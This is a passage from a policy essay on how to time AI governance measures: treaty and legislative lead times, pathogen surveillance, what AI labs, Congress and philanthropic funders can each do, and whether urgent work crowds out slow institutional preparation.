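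Earlier laws and treaties give some idea of the longer lead times. California passed SB 53 within a year of its governor vetoing a tougher bill in 2024. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Montreal Protocol came into force less than four years after scientists reported the ozone hole, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature ten years after Ireland first proposed the idea. Smaller measures can be quicker. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

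Pathogen monitoring can start quickly if the equipment is already in place. Israel had tested its sewage for polio since 1989. In 2013 it found the virus spreading before anyone was paralysed, and vaccinated hundreds of thousands of children. But those laboratories were testing for a known virus. To detect a new, engineered pathogen, a country needs broad genetic sequencing and people who can recognise something unusual in the results.

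The warnings in the last column of the table are useful only if they come early enough to act on. If a laboratory trial shows that novices have become dangerous, a company can strengthen its safeguards within weeks. A near-war between two armies that rely on AI would clearly justify negotiating a treaty, but the treaty might take another six years. People should therefore start slow measures before a clear warning comes, and use later evidence to decide whether to expand or stop them.

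Splitting a slow measure into preparation and a final decision often helps. Suppose an agreement needs four years to train inspectors and work out how to check computer chips, then two years of negotiation. If preparation starts now and a warning comes at the end of 2030, the agreement could take effect at the end of 2032, four years earlier than if preparation had waited for the warning. If no warning comes, countries will have spent money on preparation but won't have slowed anything down.

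People with quite different views about speed support this reasoning. *Radical Optionality* argues that society can't wait until transformative AI exists to start building the institutions needed to govern it, because they will take years to build. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* covers a letter that employees of leading AI companies signed in the summer of 2026. They asked for governments to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, and someone can want those tools without having decided to use them.

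### A lab, a legislature and a funder

A safety team inside an AI company should usually begin with safeguards, because it controls them and they work within months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve, and has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security work, with more than 100 others following. A limit on automated research comes next. Staff can still use a new model for security and safety research during the limit's 14-day wait, so it needn't weaken the company's defences.

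The safety team's main constraint is competition from rival companies. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company commit to advancing no faster than it safely can, unless this would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Like the clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this exception is reasonable for one company but could defeat the purpose of the commitment if every company used it. The team can reduce this problem by giving outsiders good evidence of what its company is doing, because rivals are more likely to hold back if they can see that others have.

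A legislature can bind all the companies in a country, and it can fund pathogen monitoring or hospital security without their agreement. Because it is slow, the order in which it starts work on measures matters more than the order in which they take effect. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. The new Congress could fund monitoring in its first budget while starting on a testing law. The law could include a waiting period that a regulator may lengthen later, as Amodei proposes, so that Congress wouldn't have to start over if AI research sped up.

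*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, also suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about domestic rules than international ones, but fairly pessimistic about both. It adds that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. That is another reason to have a draft ready.

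In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligence and certain traits that might lead to it. This would require large sacrifices now to prevent a danger that may be years away.

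*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. This standard favours near-term dangers, because officials might be able to prove that a model will help people make a pathogen next month but could hardly prove that a slow loss of human influence was imminent. The bill would also have let unlicensed evaluators test models and would have overridden some state laws. By late November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted licensed testers and a federal law that would mostly let states set stricter rules.

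A philanthropic funder can't make rules and has little influence over a company's next release. Its advantage is that it can pay for work with no immediate result and no political constituency, such as research on how to verify compliance with an AI treaty, or trials of pathogen monitoring that a government could later take over. A funder could also answer one of Karpf's objections by paying evaluators properly. Fifty evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, a large sum for a charity but very little compared with what AI companies spend. The evaluators would still need a law that gives them access and makes companies act on their findings.

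### Does urgent work crowd out slow work?

Some indirect evidence suggests that urgent and visible problems get more attention. Iluobe and Selvan found that African governments' statements on AI focus overwhelmingly on immediate harms. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI safety research concentrates on what models could do and neglects what happens after people start using them. Even on misuse, researchers know very little about how attackers actually use AI. The best-known incident database draws on news reports, so it mostly records what journalists chose to cover.

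Amodei's agenda may also have narrowed. His June essay covered jobs, taxes, civil liberties and geopolitics as well as safety tests, while the five legal principles he proposed in November all concern the development of the most advanced models. This is weak evidence, because the November essay had a narrower purpose. But a member of Congress who took up only the November list would leave out most of the slower structural problems.

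Urgent work doesn't always come at the expense of long-term work. Anthropic moved staff to safety from the teams that make models more capable, which increased its total safety work. A scare can also attract support for long-term measures. Amodei says policymakers became more open to regulation after Mythos Preview revealed how good AI had become at hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome it if fear of AI-assisted attacks led governments to spend more on long-neglected pandemic prevention. They would object if the money went only to measures aimed at AI.

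Urgent work is most likely to crowd out slow work when the same people choose between them every month. Suppose a team can finish one urgent task a month, worth 1 point, or spend a year on a slow project worth 20. In any single month the urgent task looks better, because a month on the slow project produces nothing usable. A team that chooses this way every month ends the year with 12 points instead of 20. A legislature can avoid this by committing money for several years, and a funder can reserve part of its budget for slow projects. A company can assign some staff to long-term work and keep them on it when an incident happens.
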